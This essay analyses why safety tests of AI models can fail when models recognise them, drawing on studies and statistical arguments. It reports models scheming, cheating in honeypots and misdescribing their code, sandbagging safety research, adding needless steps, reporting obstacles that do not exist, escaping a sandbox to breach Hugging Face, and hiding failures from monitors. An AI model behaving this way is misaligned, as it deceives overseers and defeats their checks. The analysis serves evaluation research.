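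Brandão and colleagues use coins to show why convexity matters. A tester wants to distinguish a fair coin from an adversary who has two biased coins, one with a 1/3 chance of heads and one with a 2/3 chance. If the adversary picks one of them at random before each toss, the results look exactly like those of a fair coin. Similarly, a dangerous system that fails 0% of the tests it recognises and 5% of the rest has an overall failure rate of 1%, the acceptable rate, if it recognises 80% of the tests. Unless the evaluator can limit the share of tests the system recognises, the hypotheses that it is acceptable and that it is dangerous overlap.

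### What the bound has to cover

An evaluator who uses such a test has to justify an upper limit on *r* from outside the test, because a record with a 1% failure rate is just as likely from an acceptable system as from a dangerous one with *r* at 0.8. The limit has to apply to the tests that the system would otherwise fail, since the average over all tests may be far lower. It also has to hold after every possible series of earlier results, because a limit that holds only on average isn't enough if recognition grows as testing goes on.

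If the assumed limit on *r* is slightly too low, the guarantee can fail. For example, if the evaluator assumes *r* is at most 0.5 but *r* is really 0.7, the dangerous system fails on 1.5% of tests, and the robust test clears it about two times in three.

A model's written reasoning can show an evaluator only some of the cases in which it recognized a test. If a monitor correctly identifies recognition in 20% of samples, the true share is at least 20% but could be much higher. In OpenAI's log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

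## What experiments show about models that recognise tests

Since 2025, several groups have measured how often AI models recognise tests and whether recognition changes what they do. One of the first results came from OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to reduce scheming in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. The researchers trained both models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, as a proxy for scheming. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

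OpenAI warned that these results might partly reflect models getting better at recognising tests. The recognition model from the running example gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose the training only taught o3 to behave well in tests it recognises, and it still acts covertly 13% of the time in real use. To score 0.4%, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. That is a high rate, so the training probably did improve o3's conduct. But if o3 recognised even half of such tests, its true rate of covert action would be 0.8%, twice the measured rate. OpenAI also found that rare but serious failures remained.

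To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and measure the effect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Recognising the test therefore made these models look safer than they were.

Anthropic got a similar result by changing a model's internal activity. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, quotes the system card (the safety report released with a model) of a Claude model newer than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's researchers had identified several patterns of activity linked to evaluation awareness. When they inhibited one, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It then misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without any intervention, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Inhibiting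 random patterns had much smaller effects, so the increase probably wasn't due to general disruption. But inhibiting the other awareness patterns also had much smaller effects, and the largest of several measured effects is likely to be an overestimate, as is the score of the best of several prompts.

### How often models recognise tests

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment by Needham and colleagues. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. In ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the humans scored 0.81.

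These scores don't give a value for the recognition rate *r*. A model that can recognise a test when a researcher asks about it may never do so unprompted while working, and in some cases the question itself suggested to the model that it was being tested. All the models also guessed "test" too often. If they do the same in real use, the difference between test and use would be smaller.

In its work on metagaming, OpenAI instead counted how often a model raised the subject in its written reasoning. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%. That training contained no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model hadn't simply begun to call everything an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning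 length hardly changed.

Such counts probably miss cases. The model came to use words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and OpenAI's researchers noticed this only by reading many samples by hand. In five of the alignment tests, the model also mentioned Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, more often than OpenAI, usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. An evaluator who searched only for words such as "test" would have missed many of these passages. Hobbhahn notes that models also reveal their suspicions by what they do, such as searching for a file called "grader.py".

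Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

For Anthropic's newest figures, an investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test had shaped the model's behaviour, with 6 or more meaning that it had affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

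cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This makes the 43% very hard to use. If the model would have misbehaved in every one of those transcripts without its suspicion, the audit understates misconduct by 43 percentage points. If its suspicion led it to treat the scenario as a game, the audit overstates misconduct. Anthropic accepts that there is a problem. In a statement that Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes in Macedonian, the company says its new models voice suspicion of being evaluated more often than any of its recent ones, which makes their behaviour in the real world harder to assess.

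### More awareness without better behaviour

OpenAI's results on o3 don't consistently show misconduct falling as metagaming rises, which suggests that thinking about the grader doesn't always make models behave better. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets later. It then has to give a copy to a safety review board, which will refuse the upgrade if the answers seem too power-seeking. The researchers check whether the model changes its answers for the board. During training, the model reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

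In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between the end of capabilities training and the released version of o3, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log-falsification test, both fell steeply over the same period. A third test gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. Metagaming changed little in that test, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

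These comparisons don't isolate the effect of metagaming, because each later version of the model had also received more training of other kinds. But they do show that no simple rule lets an evaluator infer the size, or even the direction, of the distortion from the rate of metagaming.

### Six models in a test and in real use

These experiments all compare one test with another, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use. They studied how agents decide to respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during a long task. For each of six models, they measured the gap between its success rate in the evaluation and its success rate on comparable decisions in real use.

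According to Infobae, a news site that reported the study's figures, the evaluation tested whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Most people worry about the opposite, a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated far more often in test cases than in real ones. According to Infobae, the rates were 57.0% to 83.7% in test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% in real ones, depending on the model. The rates in real cases are surprisingly high, given that OpenAI's earlier work on metagaming had confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The models and methods were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.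 But Hsu and Arnesen's real cases also all contained something like a warning or an obstacle, which an agent might expect to find in a test. A model may therefore seldom mistake real work for a test in general, but do so quite often at the moments that matter for safety.

What the models thought the test was for made a large difference:

| What the model thought the test measured | Success rate |
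| --- | --- |
| Respect for warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resistance to prompt injection (incorrect) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file. An agent that expects such an attack has a reason to ignore a warning it finds, since the warning might be part of the attack. If it ignores the warning, it fails a test of whether it respects warnings because it is trying to pass a test of whether it resists prompt injection. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often named an incorrect objective.

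The table alone doesn't show that the guess causes the failure, because a model that reads a warning carefully might be more likely both to guess the purpose of the test and to obey the warning. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or an incorrect objective shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

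This intervention is the strongest part of the study, but it has two limitations. First, the models already suspected a test in most attempts, so telling them about it gave them little new information. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that awareness is harmless. An evaluator would learn more by removing the suspicion. Second, telling an agent that a test measures respect for warnings also reminds it to respect warnings, and that reminder might improve its behaviour in real use too.

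Wrong guesses probably can't account for the whole gap either. Suppose a model does as well in the test as in real use when it guesses correctly, and 38.5 points worse when it guesses wrongly, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table. A gap of 10.2 points then requires wrong guesses in about 26% of attempts, which is plausible. A gap of 37.4 points requires them in 97% of attempts, but no model even mentioned being evaluated in more than 83.7%. These rates may differ between models, so this is only a rough check.

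The models may also have done worse in the test because its cases were harder. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen describe the matching between test cases and real ones as approximate, and say that having only six models limits their conclusions. If the warnings in the test were easier to overlook than those in the Codex logs, all six models would do worse in the test whether or not they recognised it as one. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because they share the same test and the same matching.

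In the running example, a higher failure rate in tests than in real use causes false alarms. If an acceptable system that fails on 1% of real requests had a failure rate 10.2 points higher in tests, Wald's test would clear it less than once in 1,000 attempts. The thresholds don't prevent this, because the test itself causes the extra failures.

### A single line in the prompt

Eight days after Hsu and Arnesen's study, a forum post described a model that reacted strongly to being told about a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat. The author added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table shows how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut with and without that line:

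| Model | Without the line | With the line | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 7% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 79% |

The line affects Fable 5.2 as an *r* of about 0.8 would in the recognition model, the point at which a dangerous system's results look just like an acceptable one's. The effect of awareness could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If so, its rate of shortcuts would have been above 34% had it suspected nothing.

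Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found no significant effect from merely announcing an evaluation. The results may differ because peralice's line also describes what the benchmark measures. A model that reads "agent behaviour" can easily infer that it shouldn't cheat, so the line is closer to naming the correct objective. Fable 5.2 may also respond differently from the six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

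peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The result comes from a single environment, and the author chose the added line because it had been the most telling change in an earlier post. After a reader's comment, peralice also dropped a title that had called the model paranoid.

The post contains some further evidence that Fable 5.2's good behaviour is specific to recognisable traps. On peralice's benchmark of such traps, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In some runs where the grader had reported cheating, Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own code, claiming to use slightly different numbers from the ones it used. It also cheated on a programming task that wasn't built as a trap but had exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does,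 and differs mainly in avoiding obvious honeypots. That is still a guess, because there is only one ordinary task for comparison.

Signs of grading can also make a model behave much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Many tasks in such environments are faulty or impossible, so a model can succeed only by cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated freely on benchmarks. On alignment tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view.

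Hacker Opus is an artificial case, but it shows that removing signs of a test does not always give a truer result. An evaluator who hid the grader would have found a well-behaved model, and might have had no warning of what it would do in graded work. An evaluator who left the grader visible would have greatly overstated the risk in ordinary conversations.

### Finding deliberate underperformance

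Researchers have had limited success at detecting sandbagging, as the auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues showed. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that a model might underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities because a person told it to, or of its own accord, for instance to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. The company also says that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

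*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on a more recent case. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra, the company's flagship model, was doing oddly poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

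To check the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra matched programming tasks, which the prompt presented as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this difference. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap between Astra's two scores grew by half.

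The comparison shows that the framing affects Astra's performance, but not why. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says the company has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats the tasks as suspect but avoids refusing them openly. The method also detects the effect only in averages. Because Astra left most items undone under both framings, an evaluator can't tell from a single poor result whether it was holding back.

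Matched tasks are also limited as a check on capability tests because the evaluator has to guess which feature of the task makes the model hold back. If Astra had underperformed equally under both framings, the gap would have been zero.

### Forecasts from real conversations

One way to keep a model from recognising a test is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted several kinds of misbehaviour to produce a forecast for each. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the results.

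The new models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations, so recognition should distort the forecasts very little.

The forecasts were fairly good. Across 60 combinations of a release and a kind of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and tend to stay that way from one release to the next, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the prediction that every rate would stay the same. Their forecasts were more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average.

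The simulation was more useful when rates had changed. Where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But in one case its prediction was far too low. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1, 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

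Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. That accuracy is useful for misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 turns. In the running example, however, the acceptable and dangerous rates differ by a factor of five, so errors of this size would often leave the evaluator unable to choose between them. For example, a forecast of 2.2% would be within a factor of 2.3 of both.

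The method is also weakest for agents that use tools. Most of the experiments used ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out Codex, where Hsu and Arnesen found their gaps. In its later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can show the model that its environment is artificial. Anthropic has similarly based test scenarios on real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. Business Standard reports that Anthropic doesn't intend to rely on realism alone.

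### Comparing models and correcting their scores

OpenAI concludes from Hsu and Arnesen's results that the warnings test still seems useful for comparing models, because models that scored better in it also tended to do better in real use. The evidence is thin. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and OpenAI's post doesn't report the correlation. The conclusion is still plausible, because a distortion that affects similar models in similar ways can leave their ranking unchanged even when every score is wrong.

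Correcting the scores is much harder. Suppose a seventh model respects 46.1% of warnings in the test, the overall rate in the study. Adding the smallest of the six gaps gives a success rate in real use of 56%, and adding the largest gives 84%. Even if the seventh model were drawn in the same way as the first six, its gap would have a 2 in 7 chance of falling outside their range. We can't assume that it is, because new models are better at recognising tests than the old ones.

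A correction can quickly go out of date, as the two Fable models show. An evaluator who measured the effect of the added line on Fable 5.1 would have found an effect of 7%. If she had used that figure to correct her results for Fable 5.2, she would have been wrong by a factor of about eleven. In the running example, a change of that size between two versions raises the chance of clearing a dangerous system from about 7% to about 97%.

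Such a jump can also distort comparisons between models. If peralice is right that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheat about equally often outside recognisable traps, a benchmark that shows one cheating three times as often as the other ranks them by how well they recognise traps. Rankings by test score are probably most reliable when the models recognise tests at similar rates and draw the same conclusions about what the tests measure. An evaluator would need to check both conditions before relying on a ranking.

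A model can also behave differently in tests and in use for reasons other than recognising the test. OpenAI's evaluations missed the misconduct of its long-running model partly because tests designed for shorter tasks give a persistent model fewer chances to go wrong. To correct for this, the evaluator would have had to raise the measured failure rate, whereas correcting for Hsu and Arnesen's gap would mean lowering it.

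Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly. This should work well for common decisions, such as whether to heed a warning, because they come up often in real use. It will be much slower for rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that at least one contains a failure, and will count that failure only if the monitor detects it.

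## What statistical repair can and cannot restore

The statistical remedies for correlated, changing and strategic results alter how an evaluator scores her tests or how many she runs. They can only work if an acceptable system and a dangerous one would produce different results. The argument that testing can fail completely has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test shows only how a system behaves while someone is testing it.
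2. If an acceptable and a dangerous system would produce the same test results with the same probabilities, no test can tell them apart, whatever its stopping rule.
3. A dangerous system that recognises tests may behave in them exactly like an acceptable one.
4. Passing such a test is then no evidence that the system is acceptable.

The second premise is a theorem. The other two are claims about AI systems and how people test them, and an evaluator can sometimes make them false.

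### Why no stopping rule helps

P₀ is the probability distribution over everything the evaluator might observe if the system is acceptable, and P₁ is the distribution if the system is dangerous. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between any one event's probability under P₀ and its probability under P₁.

Let A be the event that the evaluator doesn't clear the system, either because she judges it dangerous or because her test never ends. The false-alarm rate *a* is then P₀(A), and the false-clearance rate *b* is 1 − P₁(A). Adding the two gives

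a + b = 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A)) ≥ 1 − TV

The inequality holds because the gap for this particular event can't exceed the largest gap for any event.

The proof holds for any stopping rule. Whether the evaluator stops after test 72 depends only on the first 72 results, and perhaps on a coin toss, so A is always an event to which P₀ and P₁ assign probabilities. The proof also holds when she chooses each test based on earlier results. If both systems would respond to her next test with the same probabilities after every possible history, then every complete record has the same probability under either system, and TV is 0.

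Her false-alarm and false-clearance rates must then sum to at least 100%. She could do as well by clearing every system untested, which gives rates of 0% and 100%. After a pass, she is exactly as confident as before that the system is acceptable. If nine in ten of the systems she sees are acceptable, nine in ten of those that pass are acceptable too.

Keeping both error rates at 5% requires a TV of at least 0.9. In the running example with independent results, TV is 0.04 after one test and 0.72 after 72 tests, and it approaches 1 as testing continues. A shared blind spot with probability *c* limits TV to at most 1 − *c* however many tests are run, so the two error rates sum to at least *c*.

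### Partial recognition

One objection to the third premise is that the two distributions would almost never match exactly. In the recognition model, they match only when the rate is exactly 80%. At any other rate, an evaluator who knew the rate could in theory tell the two systems apart.

The number of tests grows very quickly near 80%, however. By Wald's formula, an evaluator who knows the recognition rate and uses the correct likelihood needs the following number of tests on average for an acceptable system:

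| Recognition rate | Dangerous system's failure rate in tests | Average tests for an acceptable system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 107 |
| 0.70 | 1.5% | 2,770 |
| 0.75 | 1.25% | 9,750 |
| 0.79 | 1.05% | 217,000 |

She also has to know the rate, and she can't learn it from the test results. If she knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.9, it could be 0.8, and for a system with that rate her error probabilities sum to at least 100% whatever test she uses. Statisticians say the hypotheses are not identified, meaning that acceptable and dangerous systems can produce the same distribution of data.

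So the argument holds even without an exact match, as long as the evaluator can't rule one out. Whether she can is an empirical question. In the honeypot experiment on Fable 5.2, adding one line about a benchmark reduced cheating by 79%, which is uncomfortably close to 80%. But other experiments found that models behaved worse in tests than in real use, and in those cases the argument gives no reason to distrust a pass.

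### Evidence from outside the test

Monitoring in real use doesn't rely on the first premise, because the evaluator no longer depends on behaviour under test. If a monitor catches half of all failures, the failure rates she observes fall from 5% and 1% to 2.5% and 0.5%, and clearance requires 146 consecutive requests without an alert.

The same problem can return, though, if a dangerous system can hide its failures from the monitor. Suppose an acceptable system fails on 1% of requests and the monitor catches half of those failures, while a dangerous system fails on 5% and the monitor catches only a tenth. Both produce alerts on 0.5% of requests, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by their alerts. She can test the monitor by planting known kinds of failure and counting how many it finds, but a dangerous system may hide its failures in ways she didn't think to test.

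Monitoring also detects failures only after they happen. In its post on measuring alignment, OpenAI notes that some failures are too consequential to risk in deployment, and that safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from learning what the model would have done without them. OpenAI therefore gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misconduct. The auditors change the task or environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such searches can show that a system is dangerous, but the identification argument still applies to a search that finds nothing, because that search is also a test.

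Evidence from a model's internals may distinguish two systems that behave identically but process information differently. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI first monitors a model with activation probes, which look for patterns in its internal activity, and then has other models review its reasoning and tool use.

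The bound on error rates applies to probes too. Suppose a probe flags 60% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. TV is then 0.5, so a verdict based on the probe alone has error rates that sum to at least 50%. A clean reading multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. That is useful when behaviour provides no evidence, but far short of the 19 to 1 that clearance requires. Reading the same probe a hundred times doesn't help much if it misses a system for the same reason every time.

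To estimate the 60% and the 10%, the evaluator needs systems she already knows are dangerous or acceptable. Researchers can build dangerous ones on purpose, but a system that became dangerous in some other way may have different internal activity. Using probes therefore replaces an assumption about how often a model recognises tests with one about how well results from known systems carry over to unknown ones. I expect the new assumption to be easier to study, since researchers can at least vary how they build the dangerous systems.

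OpenAI also checked its monitoring against a real attack. In July 2026, agents in one of its evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is a fair test of detection on that record because the agents couldn't have adapted to a monitor that didn't exist yet, but future agents may know about the monitor and act differently.

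### Information that fades

Even when two systems differ on every single test, an endless series of tests may not separate them. Suppose a dangerous system fails test *t* with probability 0.05/t². It fails the first test with probability 5%, the second with 1.25% and the tenth with 0.05%. If the results are independent, its chance of never failing is

(1 − 0.05/1²) × (1 − 0.05/2²) × (1 − 0.05/3²) × … ≈ 0.92

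An acceptable system that fails a fifth as often on each test has a 98% chance of never failing, compared with 92% for the dangerous system. An endless run of passes therefore favours the acceptable system by only about 1.07 to 1. The two systems' probabilities differ most for the outcome of at least one failure, which has a probability of 8.0% for the dangerous system and 1.6% for the acceptable one. The total variation distance between their test results is therefore about 0.064, so the two error rates sum to at least 93.6% however long the evaluator tests.

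A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 gives the general condition for independent results, provided that any result one system can produce on a test is also possible for the other. Let pₜ(x) and qₜ(x) be the two systems' chances of result *x* on test *t*. Their overlap on that test is

Σ √(pₜ(x) × qₜ(x))

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are the same and smaller otherwise. If the product of the overlaps of all the tests is zero, an endless series of tests distinguishes the systems perfectly. Some doubt always remains if the product is above zero, as in the example, where it is about 0.987.

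If the failure chances are 0.05/t and 0.01/t instead, the product is zero, so the evaluator can eventually tell the systems apart. But clearance would take about 5 × 10³¹ consecutive passes. Testing can therefore be infeasible in practice even when Kakutani's condition shows that it could work in theory.

Information could fade like this if a model with a persistent memory learned to recognise the evaluator's style of test. Suppose its recognition rate starts at zero and rises towards 80%, so that a dangerous system fails test *t* with probability 1% + 4%/t, while an acceptable system always fails with probability 1%. The dangerous system's excess failure rate shrinks more slowly than in the first example, but the evaluator must now detect it on top of the 1% failure rate that both systems share. The product of the overlaps is again above zero, and the error rates sum to at least 83% however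 many tests she runs. She would do better to write a new kind of test that the model hasn't learned to recognise than to run more of the old kind.

### From a past record to the future

However many tests are run, a system that behaves acceptably through the last one and dangerously afterwards can produce the same record as a system that stays acceptable. The identification argument therefore applies again, with the passage of time in place of recognition. To draw any conclusion about the next request, the evaluator has to assume something about change, such as how often a developer silently replaces a model. Change-point methods need such an assumption too, because they can only detect a change from results that come after it.

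The assumption is often a practical one about testing schedules. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assumes that if a model stays below a threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that a developer works to improve some of the abilities that its safety argument says are missing, such as situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), which makes a product more useful. It calls for a safety argument to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

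### Why data cannot establish independence

An evaluator can sometimes show that results are dependent. If ten failures in 1,000 tests came in a row, she could safely reject independence, because only 991 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ ways to arrange them make all ten consecutive.

A tester can't show that the results are independent. Scattered failures are evidence against bursts, but they are compatible with a fault that appears only every thousandth test, or with a grader who misses one kind of harm throughout. Any statistical test of independence checks for only some patterns of dependence.

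An analyst can't tell from a record with no failures whether the results are independent. All failure-free records of a given length are identical, so a test of independence gives the same answer for each of them, whatever process produced it. That answer can't be a rejection if the test is to have a low false-alarm rate, because a very reliable system with independent results would almost always produce the same record.

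### Putting the doubt into the assessment

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) proposes that an assessor who can't establish independence should state how much she doubts it. Salako and Zhao model the results with the same kind of two-state Markov chain as before.

The assessor states her beliefs about the failure rate, the probability φ₁ that consecutive results are negatively correlated, and the probability φ₂ that they are positively correlated. She doesn't have to specify how strong the correlation would be or which failure rates it would accompany. Salako and Zhao find the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with these beliefs. In this worst case, the positive correlation occurs in systems that miss the reliability target, and it is so strong that every later result repeats the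 first.

Their example uses a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a failure on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Three assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets it, and each allows a 5% chance of negative correlation and a 5% chance of positive correlation. Putting the second assessor's numbers into their theorem gives:

| Straight passes | Confidence assuming independence | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt each way |
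| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The worst-case confidence peaks at about 83% and then falls towards zero. If she lowers her doubt about positive correlation from 5% to 1%, the peak rises to just below 95%. Doubt about negative correlation makes no visible difference, because a system whose failures alternate with passes is unlikely to produce a long clean run.

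More passes reduce her confidence because a system with any failure rate above zero will eventually fail if its results are independent, even if it meets the target. After a million passes, independent results look implausible for most of the systems she considered likely. A better explanation for the record is that the system's first pass keeps repeating.

The same thing happens in the running example if there is a 5% chance that a dangerous system repeats its first result. An unbroken run of passes then favours safety by at most 7.1 to 1, so the evaluator can't clear the system on that evidence. The ratio peaks after 86 tests and is back to about 1 after 300.

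The fall depends on a questionable feature of the prior. A smooth distribution of failure rates gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so it rules out a fault-free system, the most favourable explanation of an endless clean record. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, allowing for a fault-free system brings the two kinds of confidence much closer together. Testers can't make that allowance for a language model with known failures.

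The method also covers only records without failures, whereas even an acceptable system in the running example fails about once in 100 tests. The chain can't represent software updates or correlations that vary over time. Salako and Zhao would address doubts about their model by repeating the exercise with a slightly more general model and checking whether the conclusion changes. They accept that any such model is "necessarily a postulate", so this process could continue indefinitely. The exercise is useful because it shows how much of the assessor's confidence depends on assuming independence.

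### What each remedy costs

The table lists the main failures and how many consecutive passes each remedy requires for clearance. Wald's test requires 72 when results are independent.

| Failure | Remedy | Straight passes for clearance | Assumption that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several answers to one prompt | Score each prompt once | 72 prompts, or 288 answers at four each | The evaluator knows which results belong together |
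| Shared grader or harness | Include the chance *c* of a blind spot | 143 if *c* is 5%, never if it is above 5.3% | The value of *c* |
| One result affects the next | Markov likelihood, or worst-case scoring | 144 if the correlation is 0.5, 192 if it could be anything from 0 to 0.5 | The chain has the right form and the correlation is no higher |
| Tests chosen from earlier results | E-process | 73 | The cases she chose represent the use she cares about |
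| Best of 20 prompts reported | Threshold of 400 | 146 | She has counted every attempt |
| The model changes | Restart for each version | 72 per version | She knows when it changed |
| The developer picks which runs to report | Complete log of runs | 72 | The log is complete |
| The model recognises tests | Worst-case scoring | 193 if recognition is at most 0.5, never if it could be 0.8 | The limit on recognition holds after every past |
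| Information fades | New kinds of test | No fixed number | The model doesn't recognise the new tests |

Most of the repairs need less than three times as many passes as the original test. The assumptions in the last column are a harder problem, because more tests of the same kind won't confirm any of them. Some can be checked in other ways. An outside auditor can look for missing runs, and an evaluator can plant harmful answers to see whether a grader notices them. An assumed limit on test recognition is much harder to check, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

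Doubts about the assumptions also add up. Suppose that, for a dangerous system, there is a 5% chance that the limit on recognition is wrong, a 3% chance that the grader has an unsuspected blind spot and a 2% chance that the log is incomplete. If a test has a false-clearance rate of 5.3% when its assumptions hold, its overall rate could be as high as 15.3%. A stricter threshold can reduce the 5.3%, but not the 10 percentage points added by doubts about the assumptions.

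### How safety cases treat the remaining assumptions

In other industries, engineers state such assumptions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A test result supports one claim in the argument, and each assumption behind the result becomes another claim that needs its own evidence.

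*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The identification argument affects these differently. To support a claim of trustworthiness, the evaluator must be able to tell a well-behaved system from one that only behaves well in tests. She doesn't need to do this for a claim of control, which should hold even if the system is dangerous, but she does have to show that the controls would work against a system trying to defeat them.

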